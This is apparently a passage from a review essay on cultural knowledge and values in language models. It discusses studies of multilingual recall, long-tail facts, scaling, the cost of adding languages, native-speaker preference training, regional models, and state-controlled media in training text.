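A model may give a local answer in one language and miss it in another. In the mythology study, models named Greek figures correctly more often in English than in modern Greek, by 24 points, and Egyptian figures more often in English than in Arabic, by 18 points. For Chinese and Finnish figures, models did better in the local language, by 7 and 6 points respectively. Chelombitko and colleagues attribute these differences to the language in which people mainly write about each tradition today.

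Asking in both English and the local language recovered more names than asking in English alone. On 12 of the models, the researchers compared ten English wordings with five in English and five in the local language. They counted a name as found if most of the wordings in either set of five produced it. The share found was 23 percent with English alone and 28 percent with both languages. This is stronger evidence of unused knowledge than the probe provides, because the models produced the extra names themselves.

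Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate knowledge of a culture from command of its language. They gave about 80 models multiple-choice questions in English and 13 other languages. Some questions were about local matters and came from regional exams and similar sources. Others, on general subjects, had the same answer everywhere. The researchers estimated each model's ability $\theta$ and each question's difficulty $b$ from

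$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

and compared the abilities in the two languages. On general questions, every model did better in English. In Telugu and Nepali, the average disadvantage was 1.22, which means that a question a model would get right half the time in English would be right only 23 percent of the time. On local questions, the disadvantage shrank to 0.27, or 43 percent in the same example. Subtracting one gap from the other leaves an advantage of 0.95 for the local language. This adjusted advantage was positive in 98 percent of the combinations of model and language. The researchers conclude that local languages give better access to local knowledge but that weak language skills often hide it.

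Another explanation is that translation makes questions harder. The general questions came from a set that translators had mostly adapted from English, while a model translated the local ones from the local language into English. Each kind of question would therefore be easier in its original language, and both differences would raise the adjusted score. Native speakers checked the English translations of the local questions, which should reduce the problem, but a good translation can still lose a familiar phrase or the usual name for something.

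The unadjusted results matter more to users. Four commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered local questions better in the local language for most of the languages tested. Among the other models, this was most common in Chinese and French, and in models built in the region. Five models adapted to Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic also answered local questions better in their own language. For Persian and Arabic, however, the adjusted advantage was slightly smaller than in general-purpose models, which suggests that the extra training improved the models' command of the language more than their knowledge.

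The questions about local matters all named the country and were multiple choice. A model that picks the right answer to such a question in Hindi might still describe an American wedding when someone asks in Hindi how to plan a wedding.

### Which failures look like missing knowledge

When a model gives a wrong default answer about a familiar fact in a well-documented country, the best explanation is that it has the relevant knowledge but doesn't use it. For example, a model that calls a pumpkin green as soon as the prompt mentions Japan already knows what color Japanese pumpkins are, so it doesn't need more text about Japanese vegetables. More web text might still teach it which clues point to Japan, but post-training examples that reward using those clues would address the fault more directly.

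Less familiar facts about the same countries often seem to be present in models but hard to retrieve. Models recognize many gods that they can't name, give some names in only one language, and mention rarer customs after steering. Better retrieval and more text could both help.

For Morocco, Assam, Ethiopia and northern Nigeria, the knowledge is more likely to be missing, at least in models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Naming the country or steering the model brought out little about Morocco, and wrong answers about the other three often looked like guesses. Yu and colleagues recommend that developers prioritize adding knowledge of such places to their models. Larger commercial models may already contain much more of it, but outside researchers generally can't examine their internal states.

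Everyday norms are the hardest case to classify as missing or unused knowledge. In the study of 90 societies, recent commercial models were poor at judging which societies were stricter, even when the prompt named the society, and using the local language helped only a little. This looks more like missing knowledge than the pumpkin example does. But a model might have learned many scattered remarks about how people in Algeria behave on a bus and still be unable to combine them into a rating. The studies of internals have mostly tested facts that fit in a few words, rather than scattered knowledge like this.

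## Whether larger and more multilingual models do better

Most of the models that seemed to show little knowledge of Morocco, Assam or Ethiopia were small, so a larger model might answer better even without new text. A model trained on more languages might also answer better, because its training text would include what people in those places write for one another. But a model can learn more about a society and still express the same values, and still give the same answer when nobody names that society. The evidence that scale helps is much stronger for knowledge than for default answers or values. Most of that evidence also doesn't isolate the effect of size, since developers tend to change the training text and the post-training along with the number of parameters.

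### Rare facts

Models are much better at recalling facts that appear often in their training text. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took trivia questions, such as where the poet Dante was born, and counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject and the answer (here, Dante and Florence). BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55 percent when there were around 10,000. The questions about rare facts don't seem to be harder in general, since people who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest documents.

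To test whether the documents caused the difference, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell most on the questions for which many documents had been removed. The second model was trained on 30 percent less text, which made it slightly worse in general, but the pattern is still good evidence of a causal link.

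In the same figures, accuracy rose by about 10 points for each tenfold increase in documents between 10 and 10,000. At that rate, a corpus five times as large with the same composition would add roughly 7 points. Kandpal and colleagues expected only small gains from such an increase. They also doubted that more varied sources would help much, because five datasets collected by different teams agreed closely on which facts were common and which were rare (correlations of 0.87 to 0.97). But those datasets were almost entirely in English and relied heavily on the web and Wikipedia, so their agreement is weak evidence about how much text deliberately gathered from neglected places would help.

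Larger BLOOM models answered more questions about rare facts correctly. They were all trained on the same corpus, so they test the effect of size better than most models do. But accuracy rose so slowly with size that matching humans would take between a quadrillion and a quintillion parameters (the paper gives both figures). Giving a model a Wikipedia passage that contained the answer worked far better, especially for rare facts.

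A newer study found the same two influences in much larger models. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. Software checked whether each reference existed and had the right details, and another model judged whether it was relevant. For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the best-fitting curve was

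$$\text{quality} = \sigma\left(1.48\,\log_{10}P + 0.46\,\log_{10}S - 5.19\right)$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters in billions, $S$ is the number of published works on the topic, and $\sigma$ converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. By this formula, a model with 70 billion parameters scores 0.58 on climate change and 0.15 on rural school dropout. A model with 405 billion scores 0.81 and 0.35. Both scores improve, but the gap between the topics stays about the same.

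The formula also implies that doubling a model's size helps about as much as having ten times as many works on a topic. This probably understates the value of text, because new papers mostly add new facts instead of repeating old ones, and the number of papers is only a proxy for what the models were trained on. The formula may also overstate the effect of size, because newer and bigger models are often trained on better text. Smith and colleagues point out that only controlled training runs could separate these influences. Their formula leaves about 40 percent of the variation unexplained, and models of the same size sometimes differed by as much as 0.23.

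Even very large models remain weak on rare topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout. The researchers estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on rural school dropout through size alone. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews earlier work and similarly concludes that scaling has improved average performance, but failures on rare and cultural knowledge persist.

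A model that lacks a rare answer may fall back on a common one, and in such cases a larger model should give less uniform answers. When a Llama model with one billion parameters listed references on political science, for example, eight of the nine were the same book, Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Larger Llama models listed less famous work. The median real reference from the 8-billion-parameter version had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. All the topics were in English, though, and listing references is a very different task from knowing what guests bring to a wedding.

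### The cost of adding languages

Training on more languages gives a model more local writing to learn from, but the languages must share a limited number of parameters. Each added language can therefore make the model slightly worse at the others, an effect researchers call the "curse of multilinguality". Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *ATLAS*, the largest study of its kind, with 774 training runs and models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. Because they trained the models themselves, they could change the model size, the amount of text and the number of languages separately, which isn't possible when comparing finished chatbots.

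They extended the usual scaling law to

$$L = E + \frac{A\,K^{\phi}}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,K^{\psi}}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $K$ is the number of languages, $L$ is now the error in predicting text in a single language, and $D$ is the amount of text in that language. As before, $N$ is the number of parameters and $E$ is the error that no increase in size or text can remove. If $\phi$ is above zero, extra languages use up the model's capacity. If $\psi$ is below zero, they also reduce the amount of text the model needs in each language, because it can apply what it learns from one language to another.

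The estimates were 0.11 for $\phi$ and −0.04 for $\psi$. If a developer quadruples the number of languages without changing the model's size or the text per language, the error due to limited capacity grows by about 16 percent and the error due to limited text shrinks by about 5 percent. To keep performance from falling, the developer would need a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, which requires nearly four times the computing power. Each language would then have 32 percent less text than before. The curse is therefore mild, and a larger model relieves it more effectively than additional text does.

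Some languages help one another more than others. When the researchers compared pairs of languages, English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Pairs that share a script or a language family generally did better. Urdu and Pashto interfered with every other language considered. For Hindi and Swahili, longer training brought diminishing returns because the runs had to repeat the same text many times. A multilingual model is still a good starting point for a language with little text. With a budget of fewer than about 144 billion tokens, continuing to train one usually worked better than starting from scratch.

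These laws describe errors in predicting text, which can fall when a model learns more grammar but nothing about culture. The formula includes the number of languages but not where the text comes from, so it cannot show whether French text from Paris helps a user in Dakar. The training runs behind it also gave every language an equal amount of text, whereas real web collections are extremely uneven.

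### Proverbs, insults and threats

Some tests ask a model to use cultural knowledge instead of reciting it. *ADAGE* (Haj Ahmed and Grissom, 2026) gave 14 models short stories about modern life and asked which of four proverbs fitted each one. The stories and proverbs were in Arabic, Amharic or Japanese. In a Japanese example, a teacher checks exam papers twice for misprints before handing them out, and the right proverb is about tapping a stone bridge before crossing it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Google's Gemma 3 models. The English results come from a similar existing test.

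| Parameters | English | Arabic | Amharic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 18.4 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 22.0 |
| 1 billion | 32.0 | 30.0 | 27.8 | 28.0 |
| 4 billion | 62.4 | 50.6 | 30.3 | 55.0 |
| 12 billion | 81.3 | 65.3 | 39.2 | 85.0 |
| 27 billion | 83.0 | 70.1 | 41.3 | 86.0 |
| Guessing | 20.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

Size helped greatly in Arabic and Japanese but much less in Amharic, a language with very little web text. Haj Ahmed and Grissom call the improvement in Amharic negligible. It was for the Qwen 3 models, which scored 29.6 percent with 1.7 billion parameters and 30.7 percent with 32 billion, but the Gemma models gained 17 points. The researchers suggest that extra parameters help only once a model has a minimum command of the language. If so, a larger model and more Amharic text would each help more when combined with the other.

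Two models of the same size can also score very differently. Aya Expanse 8B beat the older Aya 8B by 9 points in Arabic, although neither did better than guessing in Amharic. Haj Ahmed and Grissom credit the newer model's training data, but the two versions probably differ in their post-training as well. The comparisons in the table are uncertain for a similar reason, because a developer may train the larger models in a family on more text. The Amharic test is also less reliable than the others. A model generated the stories, and three judge models flagged 38 percent of the questions as doubtful, though excluding these hardly changed the best models' scores.

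Larger models sometimes do worse. In *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested two Llama models on recognizing abusive comments. They scored them using F1, a measure out of 100 that falls when a model misses abusive comments or flags harmless ones.

| Task | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Llama 3.3, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic hate speech | 23.2 | 53.3 |
| Arabic offensive language | 38.7 | 76.9 |
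| Bengali racism | 50.7 | 35.3 |
| Bengali threats | 45.7 | 30.7 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that making a model larger does not necessarily improve its cultural awareness. Their comparison is too weak to establish this, because the models come from different releases as well as differing in size. The Bengali scores are also unstable, because only 48 of the 999 comments were racist and 70 were threats. A model that labels slightly more comments as abusive may score much lower. When the larger model was given a different prompt, based on methods from anthropology, its score for threats fell from 30.7 to 0, even though its knowledge of Bengali was the same under both prompts. After fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples made for these tasks, both models averaged about 51 in Bengali. The larger model's low score was therefore probably due more to how it applied the label than to what it could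 understand.

### Language ability and local values

A model can understand Danish proverbs without giving answers that reflect Danish opinion. Rystrøm and colleagues examined whether these two abilities improve together, using Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. They tested six models from 2022 to 2024: three sizes of Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters) and three successive OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o).

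Their prompts described a researcher who interviews ten representative citizens about a topic, such as whether divorce is justifiable, and asked the model to summarize the interviews. No prompt named a country, so the language was the only clue to where the citizens lived. GPT-3.5 then labeled each imaginary citizen as for or against. If seven of ten were in favor, the model's score for that answer was 70 percent. They used 35 topics with many variations in wording, and collected between 111 and 299 usable replies for each combination of model and language. They measured cultural alignment as the rank correlation between the model's scores and the real shares in favor, which they took from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart.

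The best alignment was only about 0.4. On a closely related measure, most pairs of the countries studied had correlations of 0.7 to 0.95. Another country's survey results would therefore usually have been a much better guide to Danish opinion than any of these models' answers. A rank correlation also ignores how far apart the shares are, so the test can't detect compression.

Rystrøm and colleagues used a regression to test whether models with better language skills are also better aligned. For each model family and language, they estimated how alignment changes with a model's average score on standard tests in that language. They adjusted for how consistent each model's answers were and allowed each model its own baseline level of alignment. In the Gemma family, higher scores went with better alignment in all four languages. In the OpenAI family, the relationship was clearly positive only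 in English (coefficient 0.11). The coefficients for Portuguese (0.09) and Danish (0.01) were not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the Dutch coefficient was negative (−0.19).

Each of these trends rests on three models, and none isolates the effect of language ability. Google trained the two smaller Gemma models to imitate a stronger model but trained the largest in the ordinary way, so the three differ in more than size. OpenAI changed its models' size, data and post-training from one release to the next and published few details. The tests of language ability also differ by language. The English tests include school mathematics and programming, the Danish ones include idioms, and the Portuguese ones include Brazil's bar exam. The contrast between the families could come from any of these differences. Rystrøm and colleagues also suggest that language skills may improve alignment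 only up to some level, which the OpenAI models had already passed.

A model's consistency predicted its alignment better than its language skills did, with a coefficient of 0.62. Consistency here means the correlation between a model's scores on the same topics when the questions are worded differently. It was lower for the models than for human samples, which ranged from 0.66 to 0.84. Part of this link is arithmetic, because random variation weakens any correlation:

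$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{c}$$

where $c$ is the consistency of the model's scores and the survey figures contain little error. If $c$ is 0.25, a model whose underlying opinions matched Denmark's perfectly would still get an alignment score of only about 0.5. A newer model might therefore appear more Danish simply because it answers more steadily. The adjustment for consistency in the regression deals with this problem only in part.

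*Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) found that larger models generally fitted a statistical model of shared cultural beliefs better. The larger group included GPT-4o and several Llama and Qwen models, while the smaller group consisted of two Qwen models and Microsoft's Phi-3. The effect of size is similarly unclear here because the groups also differed in developer and release.

Rystrøm and colleagues also tested for bias toward American values by checking whether a model's answers in a language matched American opinion better than opinion in the countries where people speak that language. All six models showed this bias in English, five in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. In Dutch, the bias shrank as the Gemma models grew. In Danish, mainly the early models had it. But the bias did not change significantly in English or Portuguese, so better models did not reliably lose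 it.

A model's alignment with public opinion can improve without its answers becoming more local. As the Gemma models grew, their Portuguese answers came closer to opinion in Brazil and Portugal, but also to opinion in the United States and the world as a whole. The larger models were probably better at reproducing opinions that people hold in most countries. GPT-4o scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo on all three Portuguese tests, yet its alignment in Portuguese fell to roughly GPT-3.5's level.

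These prompts named no country. When Ziems and colleagues named the population, their models' errors on World Values Survey questions fell steadily as computing power rose. The two studies are compatible if larger models learn more about what Danes think but don't necessarily use that knowledge when somebody writes in Danish. Newer models don't always do better even when the prompt names the society, since GPT-5.4 compressed the differences in everyday norms slightly more than GPT-5 did.

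### The range of claims in an answer

Alignment compares a model's answers with majority opinion, so it can improve while the answers become less varied. In the largest study of variety, *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), Wright, Masud and colleagues tested 27 models released between late 2022 and August 2025. They gave each model 200 differently worded requests in English on each of 155 topics. Thirty topics were general, such as marriage or free speech, and the rest were people and events from 12 countries. Another model split the 1.7 million replies into 70 million claims, and software grouped the claims that meant the same thing.

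The diversity score is

$$D = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of claims in group $i$. This turns entropy into a number of claims: a model that made 1,000 different claims equally often would score 1,000, and favoring some of them would lower the score. Because a larger sample turns up more rare claims, the researchers trimmed the samples until each captured about the same proportion of what its source would eventually produce.

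Newer models generally scored higher on diversity than older ones, except in the Qwen family, and GPT-5 and Gemma 3 improved the most. But every model scored below the top 40 Google results for the same topics. The search results averaged 3,110, while GPT-5, the best of the models, averaged 2,621, about 16 percent lower. The real gap is probably wider, because the sample of web pages captured less of what was available than the samples of model answers did. The comparison over time doesn't show what caused the improvement, since each new release changed the data, the post-training and often the model's size. Newer models may also write in more detail, which would add distinct claims without adding points of view.

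Within this general rise, larger models were less diverse than smaller ones. The regression estimated diversity scores of about 1,130 for models with up to 8 billion parameters, 910 for medium-sized models and 724 for those with at least 27 billion. Wright and colleagues suggest that larger models memorize more and so return to the same claims. Errors could also explain the difference, because small models invent more, as the references with wrong dates showed, and Wright and colleagues didn't check whether claims were true. A model could raise its score by giving a different false birthplace for Nelson Mandela every time. Some of the variety that larger models lack may therefore be errors, but the study doesn't show how much.

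Retrieval, in which software looks up documents and adds passages from them to the prompt, raised the average score by about 70 percent, from 940 to 1,596. This comparison isolates the effect better than those of size or release date because it used the same models with and without the documents. But topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China gained more than those from the other countries. The gain was larger where the search results were more diverse (a correlation of 0.73), and the researchers had run the searches from the United States. Retrieval can supply knowledge that a model lacks, but it also brings in the search engine's imbalances.

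Without retrieval, most countries had similar scores, but Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Brazil scored higher. Ethiopia's higher score may not be a good sign, because a model that knows little about Ethiopian history might also produce varied claims by making them up.

For eight countries, Wright and colleagues compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles on the same topics in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English articles significantly more for five of the countries and the local-language articles significantly more for none. Some preference for English sources is natural because all the requests were in English. But the models were also trained on a great deal of text in other languages, and what local writers say about their own history still appeared less often in the English answers. Adding more local-language text may therefore do little for someone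 who asks about that history in English.

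## Experiments that add cultural data

Researchers can test the effect of extra data more directly by training a model on a known kind of data and comparing its answers with those of the original. They have done this with native speakers' ratings, labels on existing examples, and news from state-controlled media. The results differ widely between these kinds of data, and researchers have so far used some of the largest collections of cultural data only to test models.

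### Ratings from native speakers

The strongest direct evidence that adding cultural data helps comes from preference training. In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected 3,490 questions, mostly about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. One asks whether the time on a Chinese cinema ticket is when the film starts or when the trailers do. Nine language models answered the questions, and native speakers rated how well each reply suited the culture, from 1 to 10.

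Many of the questions came from the Aya Dataset. The researchers went through it by hand and kept 27 percent of the Chinese entries, 18 percent of the Japanese and 3 percent of the Arabic. Sahu and colleagues had automatically tagged 68 percent of Aya as cultural, but their tags also covered passing mentions of something local. The existing sources contained few questions about manners and everyday habits, so native speakers who had lived abroad searched for online posts about culture shock and wrote another 646 questions.

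For each training question, the researchers paired the highest-rated reply with the lowest-rated one and trained models to prefer the first. They had 1,513 training questions for Chinese, 644 for Arabic and 757 for Japanese, and kept 150 more in each language for testing. GPT-4o scored the models' new replies against answers written by people, and its scores correlated strongly with native speakers' ratings (0.93). The table shows average scores before and after training.

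| Model | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

To test whether more ratings help more, the researchers trained six Qwen and Gemma models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the Chinese pairs. Training on a quarter of the data, roughly 380 pairs, improved the scores, in one case by 74 percent, and larger amounts improved them further. Because only the amount of data changed, this is a cleaner test than any comparison between finished chatbots. But it covers only one culture, and it stops at about 1,500 pairs, so it doesn't show where the gains would level off.

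Guo and colleagues conclude that preference training helps strong models more than weak ones. Their averages give this only limited support, because Llama began almost as low as Mistral in Chinese and gained more than any other model. The scores for separate subjects fit the conclusion better. Mistral's two weakest subjects in Chinese were cultural entities, such as particular dishes or places, and "literacy", which covers proverbs and slang. Its scores in both fell after training. Ratings show which of two replies is better, so they are a poor way to teach a model the name of a dish it has never encountered.

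Some of the improvement is also unrelated to culture. Training Llama on general-purpose ratings translated into Arabic raised its score on Arab culture to 3.88, about the same as with the cultural ratings, although the general set had three times as many pairs. In Chinese, where the two kinds of data were similar in size, the cultural ratings raised Gemma's score from 6.49 to 6.90, while three general sets lowered it to between 6.13 and 6.38.

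The form of the data mattered too. Supervised fine-tuning on the CARE questions and model answers reduced Qwen's Chinese score from 7.29 to 5.40 and Gemma's Japanese score from 5.09 to 3.49. Fine-tuning on a general set of instructions lowered both scores even more. These models had already had extensive post-training, and a small set of examples may have undone some of it.

Ratings of this kind are fairly cheap. Guo and colleagues paid the Chinese and Arabic raters $18 an hour. If each of the 31,700 ratings took a minute and every rater earned that rate, the total would be about $9,500. The price is low partly because so few people took part. Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese raters did most of the rating, so two people's judgments represented the whole Arab world. Additional raters largely agreed with them on a sample of 75 questions per person, but the researchers had left out the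 most controversial topics.

The experiment measures whether a model gives good answers about a culture, often when the question names the country, but it doesn't measure default answers or compression. A model trained only on Chinese ratings might describe Chinese weddings better but also start describing them to people in Peru. Guo and colleagues did find that variety in the training data helps. For the same number of pairs, training on an even mix of local and foreign questions improved Llama's answers about the local culture more than training on local questions alone.

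### Selecting and labeling existing examples

Developers could also make better use of the cultural examples they already have. Sahu and colleagues tried this in two ways after tagging the Dolci fine-tuning data. They translated 50,000 of its English prompts into 66 other languages, which produced about 3.1 million examples.

One experiment fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a finished multilingual chatbot with 3.35 billion parameters, on only the 15 percent of examples with a cultural tag. The chatbot's score rose by 0.2 points from 70.8 on NormAd, a test in which a model reads a short story and decides whether somebody's behavior is socially acceptable in a given country. Its score fell by 0.8 points on a test of everyday cultural knowledge and by 5 points in mathematics.

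The other experiment kept all 3.1 million examples and added labels. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of Tiny Aya's base model, one with the labels and one without. A request for help with an email to a boss in Korea, for example, would carry labels for the task, the kind of culture involved and the country. These labels appeared after the user's prompt and again before the answer. The researchers removed every label from the prompt in half of the examples, and they also dropped about half of each example's labels at random. The model had to learn to supply the missing labels itself before answering. This should make it less dependent on users for labels than the models in Higuchi and colleagues' experiments, which did worse on short prompts without labels.

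Labels raised the norms score from 65.4 to 73.4 and the score on a social bias test by 6 points. The score for everyday cultural knowledge fell by 1 point, and the mathematics score didn't change. However, the labeled model scored only 2.6 points higher on norms than the finished Tiny Aya Global.

The two experiments differ in more than their use of labels. Tiny Aya Global had already learned from a large and carefully chosen set of examples, so it had less room to improve than a base model. Training it only on cultural examples gave it very little practice in mathematics, which probably explains why its mathematical skill declined. The cultural examples were mostly translations from English, so the other 66 languages added few new places or customs.

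The choice of test affects the comparison even more. Sahu and colleagues ran NormAd in English and in many languages, and asked the models either to answer directly or to reason step by step first. The table gives the change in percentage points for each combination.

| Version of the norms test | Cultural examples only | All examples with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Many languages, direct answer | +0.2 | +8.0 |
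| Many languages, reasoning first | +0.4 | −3.9 |
| English, direct answer | +3.4 | +2.8 |
| English, reasoning first | +1.2 | −3.7 |

The 8-point gain is the best of four results for labels, and the 0.2-point gain is the worst of four for selected examples. Selection helped a little every time, whereas labels helped only when the model answered directly. Writing the labels may prompt a model to take the setting into account before it answers, which would make them less useful when the model already reasons step by step. But this doesn't explain the lower scores. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

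Labels can't supply facts that are missing from the examples. On questions about everyday life in Assam, asked in the local language, the model trained without labels was right 7 percent of the time and the model trained with them 6 percent. Tiny Aya Global scored 8 percent with or without the extra cultural examples, but 64 percent on questions about the United States. On the norms test, labels raised scores by 11 points for Asia-Pacific countries and 5 points for African ones. The labels covered subject, task and language as well as culture and place, so it isn't clear which of these produced the gains.

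### What communities have collected

*Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models* describes one of the larger attempts to collect cultural facts that models may lack, a repository called SCALE that Google researchers helped to build. It lists foods, clothes, festivals, landmarks and other items from 29 countries in 20 languages. Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues (2026) extracted items from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro suggest up to 300 more for each country and subject. They also asked people in nine of the countries for foods, clothes and festivals that the other methods had missed, which produced about 200 new items per subject.

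Only the contributions from those nine countries are likely to be new to language models, because Wikidata is public and anything Gemini suggested was either in its training data or made up. Native annotators checked only the least-searched 30 percent of Gemini's suggestions, so errors may remain among the more popular ones. A checked item stayed in if one of three annotators accepted it. The entries are also just names, such as "kimono" in Japan or "lavash" in Armenia. Such a list can help a model mention the right dish, but it doesn't explain who serves it to whom, which critics of fact databases consider the most important part of culture.

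So far, SCALE has been useful for finding gaps. In a test that cost less than $150, Stepanyan and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro requests that named no country, such as asking what dishes to recommend to a friend who is a chef, and searched the answers for items on the list. American items were by far the most common, while items from Indonesia, Ghana and Morocco hardly appeared. The comparison may exaggerate the American lead, because countries with more Wikidata entries have more chances of a match. The researchers suggest using the data to train or steer models, but they did not try it.

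Guo and colleagues selected many of the CARE questions from the Aya Dataset, then improved models using ratings of the replies. Their result supports combining volunteers' questions, careful selection and new ratings, but it doesn't show that adding all of Aya to a model's training data would have the same effect.

Guo and colleagues also provide evidence on what the web leaves out. They asked native speakers whether they knew the answers to the questions without looking them up. They also scored the text of the top ten Google results for each question and kept only the highest score. The results for Chinese questions were:

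| Subject | Questions people could answer | Best web page (out of 10) | DeepSeek-V3 (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social norms | 96% | 2.69 | 9.03 |
| Everyday common sense | 100% | 2.90 | 9.23 |
| Cultural entities | 50% | 5.63 | 8.96 |
| Proverbs, slang and language | 56% | 6.53 | 9.30 |

Web pages were least helpful on the subjects that people knew best. Searches in English found better pages about norms and common sense than searches in the local language, perhaps because foreigners ask about habits that local people take for granted. This fits the critics' argument that some knowledge rarely reaches the web. Yet DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, answered the same questions very well. A model can combine hints from many pages that don't answer the question directly, so a poor search result doesn't prove that the knowledge is absent from the training text. There may be too few hints for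 a country with much less text than China.

### Regional models

Several countries have built models for their own languages, which adds more local-language text than any set of ratings. This appears to have worked well in Japan. Developers made the Swallow models by further training Llama, Gemma and Mistral on Japanese text and instructions. On the CARE questions about Japan, the extra training raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama's score from 2.63 to 5.69, Gemma 2 9B's from 5.09 to 6.51 and Mistral 7B's from 2.34 to 3.41.

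Those gains are much larger than the ones from ratings. The Japanese ratings alone raised Llama's score by 0.48, while the Swallow training raised it by 3.06. Adding the ratings to the Swallow models brought another 0.1 to 0.4 points. With both, the small Llama scored 6.01 and the ordinary 70-billion-parameter version scored 5.82, so in this case more local text helped more than making the model almost nine times as large. But the Swallow training combined Japanese web text with Japanese instructions, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from language and how much from cultural content. A reply in better Japanese may also get a higher score without being better informed.

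The results from India are much less encouraging. In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025) compared six models built for Indian users with six general ones, including GPT-4o. They tested the models' values using the World Values Survey and 94 other survey questions on which Indians and Americans disagree. They tested their knowledge of everyday practices with 46 questions about Indian customs and 29 stories about Indian etiquette, including one about a guest who eats with her left hand.

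The Indian models did not match Indian norms better than the general models did. Some were adapted from general models, and in some cases the regional training had made the match worse. The average American's answers were closer to Indian values than any Indian model's answers were.

The researchers also gave 115 Indians the same four writing tasks as in the 2024 study of AI suggestions, with help from either an Indian model or a general one. Both kinds of model shifted the writing toward Western or exoticized descriptions. These tasks test what happens when people use a model for ordinary work, whereas the survey questions test only the opinions expressed in its answers.

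The tests of practices are small, so a difference of several points between two models could be due to chance. The six models also leave out some regional projects, such as BharatGen's Param 1. The study is good evidence that a local language and a local label don't guarantee local values, but it doesn't show that local text never helps.

It is unclear why the results for Japan and India differ. The Japanese test mainly measured knowledge about Japan, while the clearest Indian failures concerned values. This may explain part of the difference, but the Indian models had no advantage on practices either. Japanese also has far more web text than Hindi, and India has many languages to cover. Agarwal and colleagues blame a shortage of culturally grounded data, especially for pretraining, and call for collections that communities write themselves. That is plausible, but they tested finished models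 without varying the training data, so their results don't show that the shortage is the cause.

### News from state-controlled media

Text in a local language may express a government's views more than those of the people who speak it. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, tested this by further training Llama 2 13B on news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80 percent of the model's answers to political questions in Chinese were more favorable to the government than the original model's answers. The effect carried over to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems.

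This is clear evidence that text of a particular origin can change a model's answers. It also complicates the idea that adding a language changes only the answers in that language. It is less certain how much text it would take to change a real chatbot's answers, because the researchers added the news after pretraining and without mixing in other web text. In the Chinese part of CulturaX, they found 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, with wording that matched state-coordinated news. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24 percent. A source that makes up little of the training data can therefore supply much of what a model learns about one subject.

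Commercial chatbots show a similar pattern. Nine annotators compared answers about China's leaders and institutions without knowing which language each was originally written in, and they rated the Chinese answer more favorable than the English one in 75 percent of comparisons. Across 37 countries, answers in the local language tended to favor the government more where the press was less free. A co-author, Solomon Messing, later repeated the tests with newer models, and the main results held. The correlation between press freedom and favorable answers was −0.89, and every model he tested was still more favorable to China in Chinese than in English.

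These comparisons between languages don't prove that state media caused the difference. Companies may train models to be cautious about politics in some languages, and ordinary people who write in a language may view their government more favorably than outsiders do. Waight and colleagues compared local-language answers with English ones, not with opinion surveys, so their results show that the answers favor governments, but not how far the answers are from public opinion.

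The danger is greatest in languages with little other text. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, used web addresses to identify state media pages in FineWeb and FineWeb-2. These pages make up 17.8 percent of the text in Uyghur, 8.3 percent in Turkmen and 7.8 percent in Belarusian, but only 0.2 percent in Chinese. The Chinese figure is lower than the one for CulturaX partly because a search by web address misses state news that other sites reprint.

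State funding doesn't always mean state control. In Hausa, state media supply 7 percent of pages, but nearly all of those come from outlets that the researchers class as editorially independent. State media can also be foreign. The list includes Radio Free Asia and Radio Free Europe, both funded by the United States. A developer who wants more Uyghur or Belarusian text therefore needs to know who published each page as well as its language.

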